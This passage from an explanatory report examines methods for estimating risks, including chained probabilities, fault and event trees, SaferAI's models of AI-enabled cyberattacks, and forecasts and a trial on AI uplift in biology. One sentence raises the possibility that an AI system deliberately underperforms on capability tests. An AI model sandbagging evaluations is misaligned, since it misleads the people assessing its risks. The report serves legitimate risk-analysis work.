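The superforecasters also estimated the whole risk directly, at 1%, which is five times the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. Part of the gap may arise because the product of a group's median answers usually differs from the median of its members' products. Critics of long chains would also expect such a gap.

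In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough stages and multiplying their probabilities. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put his chance of nomination at about 75%.

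The most important of the three errors Yudkowsky blames is failing to update the estimate for the next stage after each success. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 40% chance. Before the race begins, the candidate's chance of passing any one stage is 50%, as in Silver's forecast. But his chance of passing all six is 11%, not the 1.6% given by multiplying six 50% chances together, because a strong candidate tends to pass every stage. Once he has passed four, he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the last two is 72%.

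Forecasters who know all this can still adjust their estimates too little. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* says that people seem to change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can occur without it. Silver listed a contested convention as the sixth stage, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates in the fifth. Carlsmith accepts this criticism of the six premises and therefore calls their product a lower bound.

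The remaining error is a reluctance to give probabilities near 0 or 100%. If each of ten stages has a 95% chance of being passed, the chance of passing all ten is 60%. A cautious forecaster who says 80% for each will get 11%. Warnings about overconfidence can increase this reluctance, because saying 95% sounds immodest even when it is right.

These are real errors, but they do not show that multiplying is a mistake. One surprising nomination is weak evidence against a method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman denies having looked for reasons to get a low number. He had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be to justify signing up, and had hoped to reach it. He also argues that going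 through the steps protects against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go smoothly, as the Israeli curriculum team did.

Carlsmith also points out that a short argument can hide how many things have to go right. To check for bias, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six, and then with each premise reversed so that it predicted safety. Every version implied a risk of about 5%. Carlsmith admits that this agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who has already settled on 5% will tend to choose numbers that produce it. A better test would give the different versions to different people.

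### Listing causes pushes estimates up

Psychologists have run tests of that kind on lists of alternative causes and found a bias in the other direction. In a study reported in 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. Naming a possibility brings it to mind and makes it seem more likely.

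Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had found a similar effect in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be to blame. With the full tree, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the tree with several major branches removed. The share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

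A detailed list does not always exaggerate a risk. In the fault-tree study, the short list misled people because they overlooked the causes it left out. In the study of deaths, unpacking moved the estimate for natural causes towards the truth and the estimate for unnatural causes further from it, because more than 90% of American deaths were natural.

Chains and lists bias estimates in opposite directions because people do not adjust their numbers enough for how the problem is divided. When every step has to happen, the estimator multiplies, and giving each step a middling probability makes the product too small. When any one cause is enough, the estimator adds, and giving each cause a noticeable share makes the total too large. An author can therefore make a risk look small by describing it as a long chain of steps, or large by listing many separate routes to disaster.

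The same person can reach a low or a high estimate depending on whether she multiplies the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival. Suppose she thinks a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong and gives each a 50% chance. The risk is 1.6%. If she is then told that survival requires six things to go right, giving each an 80% chance may seem generous, but it makes the risk 74%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which rebuilt Carlsmith's model with probability distributions, reports a discussion of this problem. The participants thought Carlsmith's structure favoured optimism, since survival needs only one premise to fail, but they advised against simply replacing it with a structure that favours pessimism.

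A sensible check is to estimate the risk as a chain, as a list of routes, and directly, preferably with different people doing each. If two of the answers are 1.6% and 74%, at least one set of probabilities does not reflect what the estimator believes, and averaging the answers would hide this. She has to go back through the steps and find which ones she would change. If she cannot decide, the range she reports should include both answers.

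## Modelling scenarios step by step

Most harms can come about in more than one way, and an attack or accident can stop halfway and still do damage. A single chain of multiplied factors can't represent either complication, so a scenario model sets out what could happen at each step and where each possibility leads. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), who reviewed such models for use on AI, describe the work as two linked tasks: mapping the routes from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely each route is and how severe the harm would be.

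People use "scenario" to mean several things, only one of which gives the size of a risk. Some scenarios are illustrations, such as the script for a hospital's emergency drill. An illustration can expose gaps in a plan, but it has no probability and isn't evidence that the harm is likely.

Other scenarios are conditional projections, which estimate what would happen if some assumption held, such as a certain vaccination rate in an epidemic model. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* includes a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters about worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. When respondents assumed that AI had made the ability to develop elite exploits widely available, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

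Including a conditional projection in an estimate of total risk also requires the probability that its assumption holds. Suppose the chance of such a worm is 4% if the new ability doesn't spread and 12% if it does, and the ability has a 25% chance of spreading. The overall risk is then 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 12%, or 6%, so quoting 12% as the risk would overstate it by a factor of two.

### Fault trees and event trees

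A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its possible causes. If several things must all go wrong, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate. Suppose attackers can get into a company's network by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in its website, and each method works 5% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or about 10%.

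An event tree runs the other way, from a triggering event to its possible outcomes. Suppose attackers make one attempt to break into the same company and hold its files to ransom. They have a 10% chance of getting in. If they get in, the company has a 60% chance of catching them before they encrypt any files. If they do encrypt files, the backups have a 70% chance of working.

| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Expected cost |
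|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers fail to get in | 0.90 | $0 | $0 |
| They get in, but the company catches them in time | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 | $50,000 | $3,000 |
| They encrypt files, but the backups work | 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.028 | $300,000 | $8,400 |
| They encrypt files and the backups fail | 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.012 | $2,000,000 | $24,000 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **$35,400** |

The least likely outcome accounts for two-thirds of the expected cost. The company has probably seen it least often, so the numbers for it are likely to be the least reliable.

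The tree can also turn the claim that AI raises the risk into an estimate of how much. If AI doubles the attackers' chance of getting in, the expected cost doubles to $70,800. If it also cuts the company's chance of catching them from 60% to 40%, the expected cost rises to $101,200, nearly three times the original figure.

Nuclear engineers use fault trees to estimate the probabilities for the branches of event trees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind in 1975. Critics attacked it heavily for understating its uncertainty, and the commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. But the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had worried about. In March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

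### Adding uncertainty and shared causes

Nobody knows the probabilities in a tree exactly, so an analyst can give each one a distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation, as Sandberg and colleagues did for the Drake equation. Each run produces one value for the expected cost. After perhaps 100,000 runs, the analyst sorts the values and drops the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The range of the remaining values is a 90% credible interval.

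A simulation that varies only the probabilities gives a range for the average cost, which leaves out the effect of luck. Even if the company knew every probability in its tree exactly, most attempts would cost it nothing and about one in 80 would cost $2 million. The top of the interval is therefore a high estimate of the average annual cost, and a bad year could cost much more.

Bayesian networks can model causes that affect several steps. They are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects, in which the probability of each event depends on the events or conditions that point to it. Suppose a quarter of companies are badly defended. Attackers get into 28% of those and 4% of the rest, or 10% of all companies. Once inside, they escape notice 52% of the time at badly defended companies and 12% of the time at the others.

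An analyst who ignored the shared cause would average the second pair of figures across all companies, get 22%, and put the chance of an unnoticed break-in at 10% × 22%, or 2.2%. The right answer is 10% × 40%, or 4%, because 70% of the companies that attackers get into are badly defended. Yudkowsky found the same error in the forecast of Trump's nomination, where the estimate for the next stage ignored success at the earlier ones. An analyst could avoid the error without a network by using the right conditional probability, 40%, but the network shows why the figure is 40% and lets the analyst revise it if companies improve their defences.

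### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI published one of the first attempts to apply these tools to AI. Murray and colleagues set out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used it to model nine kinds of cyberattack.

1. Choose the scenarios. Types of attacker, target and attack can be combined in about 560 ways. The researchers consulted four cybersecurity experts and settled on nine combinations, favouring attacks that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.
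2. Split each scenario into factors. Expected annual damage is the number of attackers, times attempts per attacker per year, times the probability of success, times the damage per success. For the probability of success, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, such as gaining access and stealing data. An objective counts as a step only if failing at it would end the attack.
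3. Estimate the baseline risk, in which attackers get no significant help from AI. The figures come from security firms, surveys and police cases, and an expert reviews each model. To test this review, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.
4. Choose measures of AI ability. The researchers picked two benchmarks, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.
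5. Estimate how AI changes each factor. Experts imagine an AI system that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimate each factor if attackers had full use of it.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run takes all its values from the same expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about one factor can be pessimistic about the others too.

The fifth step takes the most work. SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. For a single scenario, each had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, twice. SaferAI therefore used five expert personas simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight scenarios.

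The human experts worked on a scenario in which gangs of about ten people launch ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. In the baseline, 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year, each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success causes $0.8 million of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers worked out that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs. If every ransomware criminal brought in a similar amount, ransoms would total about $600 million a year worldwide, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. The two totals are reassuringly close, but the first depends on SaferAI's own guess at the number of criminals.

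### What the models estimated

SaferAI compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of Cybench and OpenAI's o3 could solve 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the first level is no longer the state of the art.

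The simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario are below. Each cell gives the most likely value, with a 90% interval in brackets.

| | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |
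| Expected damage per year | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The most likely damage almost doubles between the two levels, and the probability of success rises more than any other factor. But the top of the damage interval is about 200 times the bottom at the first level and about 100 times at the second, and the two intervals mostly overlap, so saying that better AI "doubles the damage" would be false precision.

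The $103 million with late-2025 AI and the $102 million baseline are not comparable, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline multiplies one best estimate per factor, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. Multiplying the most likely values for each step of the attack with late-2025 AI gives a success rate of about 11%. The table's figure is only 1.6% because the experts' ranges extend a long way down, and one or two low draws are enough to make the product small. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the means of the simulated distributions with and without AI, and on that measure late-2025 AI raises the damage.

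The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the damage were much higher than the simulated experts', in places by more than a factor of ten. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the steps of the attack, differing by about 6% on average. They disagreed more about quantities such as the number of gangs, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower.

Across all nine scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates produced seven increases and two decreases.

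| Attackers | Attack | Mean damage with late-2025 AI, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Invoice fraud through phishing | Higher (largest increase) |
| One to three criminals | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| Criminal gang | Flooding a website with traffic | Higher |
| Criminal gang | Ransomware, smaller companies | Higher |
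| Criminal gang | Ransomware, large companies | Lower |
| Leading state agencies | Sabotage of a smaller power utility | Higher |
| Leading state agencies | Sabotage of a large power utility | Higher |
| The most capable states | Espionage | Lower |

The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so an increase in seven of the nine is less striking than it seems. The largest increase also has weak support, because phishing depends on deceiving people and neither benchmark tests that.

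The two decreases may be partly artificial. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. With values of 1, 2 and 30, the mean is 6.5. Lowering only the highest value to 6 reduces the mean to 2.5, so a simulated expert who merely overlooked the worst cases would appear to have found that AI makes attacks less damaging.

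To find out what drove the changes, the researchers compared the logarithms of the factors' multipliers. For example, if the number of attackers doubles, the success rate triples, damage per attack rises by 20% and attempts per attacker stay the same, the total rises 7.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the success rate accounts for 56% of that increase, the number of attackers for 35% and damage per attack for 9%. In SaferAI's results, no single factor was the main driver across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker did not contribute most in any of them. Of the steps in an attack, AI tended to help most with running malicious code, gaining access and doing the final damage, but the differences between scenarios were large.

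SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and suggest using the models to set priorities instead. Because of the artefact in the two decreases, even the ranking of the scenarios needs caution.

Yuan and Murphy (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also use Bayesian networks informed by tests of AI's cyber abilities. Their report for the University of California, Berkeley, examines AI-assisted deception, where SaferAI's benchmarks fit worst, with phishing as a case study. It also covers thresholds, the levels of risk that should trigger action. SaferAI starts with a test result and estimates how much damage it implies. To set a threshold, an analyst starts by deciding how much damage is unacceptable, then looks for the test results that would imply it. Intervals as wide as those in the ransomware table would make that hard, because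 a limit of $500 million a year lies inside the interval for both levels of AI.

### Detailed stories and missing ones

A detailed scenario can feel more likely than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less probable. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. Some judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second, although the second cannot happen without the first.

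Multiplying probabilities step by step prevents this mistake, because an extra step can never raise the probability of a path. It does not help if a vivid story makes the estimate for every step too high, or if readers remember the story and forget the number.

Detail also narrows what a model covers. SaferAI's researchers found that experts could give credible estimates only for tightly defined attacks, so their model covered a narrower range of attacks. They also left out the "leak" term, the usual allowance for unmodelled routes to harm. Suppose nine scenarios make up 30% of all cyber damage, and AI doubles the damage in each. Total damage rises by 30% if AI has no effect on other attacks and by 100% if it doubles the damage from those too, and the model cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

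Adding up the scenarios can also count some damage twice. The model of criminals who steal passwords to sell includes the ransomware attacks their customers carry out, and some of those may belong in the ransomware models. Attacks that are only possible with AI have a baseline of zero, so no risk ratio can describe them, and analysts have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts from scratch. Murray and colleagues argue that such attacks will probably be a small part of the risk over 12 months. That is reasonable for a one-year estimate made in 2025, but the argument gets weaker as the forecast period gets longer.

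### Dependence between factors

Asking for the probability of each step given success at the previous one accounts for some of the dependence between the steps of an attack. SaferAI does this, but treats the number of attackers and their success rate as unrelated for a given level of AI. In reality, more criminals will probably try an attack that has become easier. Suppose each attacker tries once, the success rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, and the number of attackers is equally likely to be 10 or 50. The average number of successes is 1.8 (6% × 30) if the two are unrelated, and 2.6 if the high values always occur together.

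Statisticians can link the factors with a copula, a function that makes them rise and fall together without changing the distribution of either one. SaferAI's researchers considered this and decided against it, because experts would have to estimate the strength of every link and might do it badly. But leaving out the links amounts to assuming that every link has a strength of zero. Running the model with no link and then with a strong one would at least show readers how much the link affects the result.

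All nine estimates will be too low if the tests understate what an AI system can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would matter more than any other parameter.

### Opponents who adapt

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with an event tree of 17 steps, covering 28 biological agents. The tree began with how often terrorists would attempt an attack and went on to their choice of target and agent, how they would obtain and produce the agent, and whether the authorities would stop them. Experts supplied probabilities for the branches, including those for the terrorists' decisions. The department then ranked the agents by their estimated risk.

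A committee of the US National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists and engineers, reviewed the model in a 2008 report. The committee found mathematical and statistical mistakes, and far more detail than the data could support. It also objected that the department had rescaled its results to show only how the agents compared, which hid the size of the risk. It advised against using the model in its existing form.

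Its most general objection was to giving terrorists' decisions fixed probabilities, as if they were mechanical failures. Unlike a machine part, a terrorist may well respond to guards at one target by choosing another. Suppose an attack on target A succeeds 50% of the time and one on target B 40% of the time, and a successful attack on either causes $100 million of damage. Experts say that attackers choose A 80% of the time, so the expected damage per attack is $48 million. The government then cuts the success rate at A to 10% by protecting it. If attackers still choose A 80% of the time, expected damage falls to $16 million. If they all switch to B, it falls only to $40 million, and assuming fixed probabilities makes the protection look four times as effective as it is.

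The committee wanted simpler models that treat terrorists as intelligent opponents pursuing their own goals. One alternative was a decision tree in which the defender acts first and the attacker then picks the most damaging response, so the attacker's choices are a result of the model instead of an input. A weakness of such models is that analysts have to know what attackers want and how much attackers know about the defences. Real attackers may also stick with a familiar method or misjudge their chances. An event tree can also allow for adaptation if experts give new probabilities for the attackers' choices under every defence the government is considering.

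SaferAI's models hold defences fixed while AI improves, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a while, but companies losing a lot of money to ransomware will spend more on stopping it. Criminals also change their methods. Cl0p, a ransomware group known for both stealing and encrypting files, increasingly just steals them. The ransomware models require attackers to succeed at both, so they leave out attacks that only involve theft.

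### Many narrow questions or one broad one

In an online exchange about SaferAI's method, one critic argued that asking cybersecurity experts directly about annual damage would give better estimates than multiplying dozens of narrower estimates. Experts answering a broad question can allow for how defenders react, how profits attract more criminals, and how governments might intervene if losses soar. A fixed formula leaves these out, and any one of them could change the answer more than all the refinements to individual steps.

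SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to think about. With a broad question, two experts may have different attacks in mind, so they might disagree only because they read the question differently. Breaking the question down also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix. But the researchers conceded that recombining the narrow answers might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrower questions.

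The researchers also said that groups agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model the organisers designed hides that disagreement. This seems right, and the remedy is to ask experts about the model's structure as well as its numbers.

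Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same cyber risk and checked them against what happened. In the decomposition experiments described earlier, splitting a question helped when people knew more about the parts than about the whole. Some parts of the ransomware question are like that, such as the share of victims who pay. But no one has data on how much an AI system that solves a particular puzzle would help a gang take over a network, and narrow questions like this may be no easier to answer than the broad one.

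SaferAI's researchers hope to use both approaches in future and investigate where the answers differ. GovAI's study of worms already combines a factor model with a direct survey. Together, they suggest that worms would plausibly do billions of dollars of extra damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. In the survey, the median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions. But the respondents could draw on an interim version of the report, so their answers are not an independent check on the model.

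## Estimating how much a cause adds to a risk

AI models could plausibly raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Making a dangerous virus takes laboratory skills that few people have, and a model that explains techniques and helps with failed experiments could let more people learn them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that testing whether AI raises the risk requires both a sound account of how it could and a robust way to check that account. It found much of the existing research speculative or limited in its methods. Researchers have since tried to estimate the size of the effect by asking forecasters about the overall risk, multiplying the factors that contribute to it, and measuring one of those factors in a trial.

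### Forecasts with and without the capability

The largest survey on the question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then forecast it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some level of biological ability by early 2026.

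| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The virology test gives a risk ratio of 5 and an added risk of 1.2 percentage points. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. In the last row, AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules, and the law requires makers of custom genetic material to check their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk the AI adds.

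The second and third rows are in a surprising order. The median forecast of the risk was higher for doing well on a test than for enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus, which is a far greater feat. The difference is small enough to be noise in the answers of 46 people. Or the experts may have taken a high test score as a sign of other dangerous abilities not mentioned in the question.

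### Why a conditional forecast can differ from a causal effect

The 1.5% and 1.25% figures are conditional forecasts, or estimates of how likely one event is if another occurs. A policymaker considering restricting an AI model needs to know the model's causal effect, which is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in an otherwise identical world without it. Subtracting 0.3% from 1.5% does not give that difference.

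One problem is that 0.3% is not the risk without the capability. It is an average over all the futures that the experts thought possible, including some in which AI passes the test. Suppose a forecaster holds the median views and gives AI a 10% chance of passing in time. If r is the risk when AI does not pass, then:

0.3% = 10% × 1.5% + 90% × r

This makes r about 0.17%, so the risk is nine times as high with the capability as without it, instead of five.

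The other problem is that a test result is also evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose that AI has no effect on the risk of an epidemic, and that biotechnology advances quickly in 20% of futures and slowly in the rest. In the fast futures, AI has a 60% chance of passing the test and the risk is 1%. In the slow ones, AI has a 5% chance of passing and the risk is 0.1%. A forecaster who learns that AI has passed should think a fast future 75% likely and put the risk at about 0.78%. If AI fails, the forecast should be about 0.19%. The forecast is about four times as high when AI passes, even though banning the AI would not lower the risk.

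The forecasts can also understate how much AI adds to the risk. An alarming test result might lead governments to tighten security, and a forecaster who expects this will give a lower figure than they would for the same AI without the extra security. The forecasts about safeguards have the same weakness, because a country that makes companies check orders for genetic material probably takes biosecurity seriously in other ways. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may therefore overstate what the two measures would achieve by themselves. A survey could get closer to the causal effect by asking experts to compare two futures that are identical until a developer either releases a particular model or withholds it.

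A rough check on the conditional forecasts soon became possible. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team of virologists, years before most of the experts thought any model would. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that the forecast for 2028 should then have risen to 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question some months later, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was 0.3%. The panel and the wording were different, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that people respond less to real test results than to hypothetical ones, or that they had come to think the test mattered less.

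### Building the estimate from factors

Righetti considered the narrower risk that one person or a group of up to five deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model divides potential attackers into three groups by education and multiplies six factors: the number of people with enough money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

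In the main AI scenario, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps people plan an attack. Nobody has added new safeguards. The table gives the values from the report's summary, with arrows where AI changes them.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
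| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three groups, an attack has a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which then kills 2.5 million people.

Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". That label must be wrong, because it would make PhDs more likely to fail than novices. The section that estimates this factor defines it as a success rate, and gives PhDs a higher value because they can offer more convincing reasons for what they buy. (That section also gives 26% instead of 33% for the other two groups.) If the third row is a success rate, multiplying the listed values gives an annual risk of 0.17% without the AI and 1.4% with it. Taking the label literally hardly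 changes the first figure but raises the second to 2.4%.

### Why the listed values do not multiply to the published result

Righetti's published figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation, and they are lower than these products.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Annual risk of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–13%) |
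| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The main figures are medians, and the brackets contain 90% credible intervals. Multiplying the listed values gives 152,000 capable people without the AI, rather than 89,000. Multiplying the table's own rows doesn't reproduce its medians either, since 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the simulated median.

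The reason is that some of the listed values are not medians. Righetti gives a range of 100,000 to 10 million for the deaths in an epidemic. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1 million, while the listed 2.5 million is close to the mean of a lognormal distribution with the same range. Using 1 million gives 1,500 deaths a year, much nearer to the simulated 2,000. The 1% success rate for graduates is also above the middle of its range, which runs from 0.1% to 4%. Adding up the three groups adds to the mismatch, because the median of a sum of lopsided quantities is generally not the sum of their medians.

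Righetti subtracts one median from the other to get 12,000 added deaths a year, worth about $100 billion. But calculating expected harm requires means, and the width of the intervals suggests that the mean is about four times the median in both cases. If so, the AI adds roughly 50,000 expected deaths a year, at a cost of about $400 billion.

### Where the sevenfold increase comes from

Changing the listed values one at a time shows how much each assumption contributes. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

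| Change | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.17% |
| Graduates' success in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| PhDs' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.69% |
| Other people's success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.81% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.38% |

Only the increase for graduates follows directly from the trial result that defines the scenario, and it accounts for a third of the added risk. (A different order would give a somewhat different split.) The rest comes from Righetti's judgement that an AI able to help graduates would help other people too, and that more people would attempt an attack if they thought it would work. Those are reasonable guesses, but a laboratory trial cannot confirm them. The AI's help with planning adds nothing to the total because Righetti assumed it would be roughly offset by the lower natural ability of the people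 who could make a virus only with the AI.

In the simulation, the number of capable people rises 11-fold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the people whom the AI makes capable belong to groups less inclined to attack. In the baseline, PhDs account for about 70% of the risk because Righetti considers them ten times as likely as graduates to attempt an attack.

The share of people who would try is one of the least certain factors. Righetti started from past cases of terrorism and judged that about two science graduates in 30 years might have attempted to cause an epidemic if they could, or 0.01 per million people a year. Recorded plots against US presidents give a rate about ten times as high. Righetti chose a value between these, 0.03, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may miss plots that the police stopped early or the plotters abandoned.

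Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and supplied their own numbers. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.1% (0.01–1%) to 0.6% (0.1–3.3%), which is close to Righetti's result. Individual reviewers' estimates differed much more. One reviewer could not see AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another expected AI to have a stronger effect than most people did. On some factors, two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The agreement between the medians is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's estimates before giving their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is not a fully separate check either, since Righetti used its answers as evidence for several factors.

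### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much a tool improves people's success at a task, compared with not having it. When Righetti wrote, nobody had published a large trial of AI's uplift in a real biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025.

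The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus but used harmless materials. They received goals and equipment but no protocols. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

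Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main measure. Parry and colleagues had collected forecasts of these figures from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
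| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |

The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, while the virologists greatly overestimated them for both groups. But the virologists expected the smallest proportional gain from AI, so their medians were closest to the actual uplift. There were only 17 virologists, so this could be chance.

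### What nine successes can rule out

One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical, so the trial is no evidence that AI made people do worse. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is strong evidence against a fivefold gain but not against a doubling. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. They calculated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

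The result is more informative in percentage points. A standard calculation from the same nine successes gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −10 to +7 points. That excludes both the 15-point gain between the forecasters' medians and the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario, at least for the models of mid-2025 and for these tasks, which were simpler than making a real virus from start to finish.

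Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the results fit a modest gain better than no effect or a large one.

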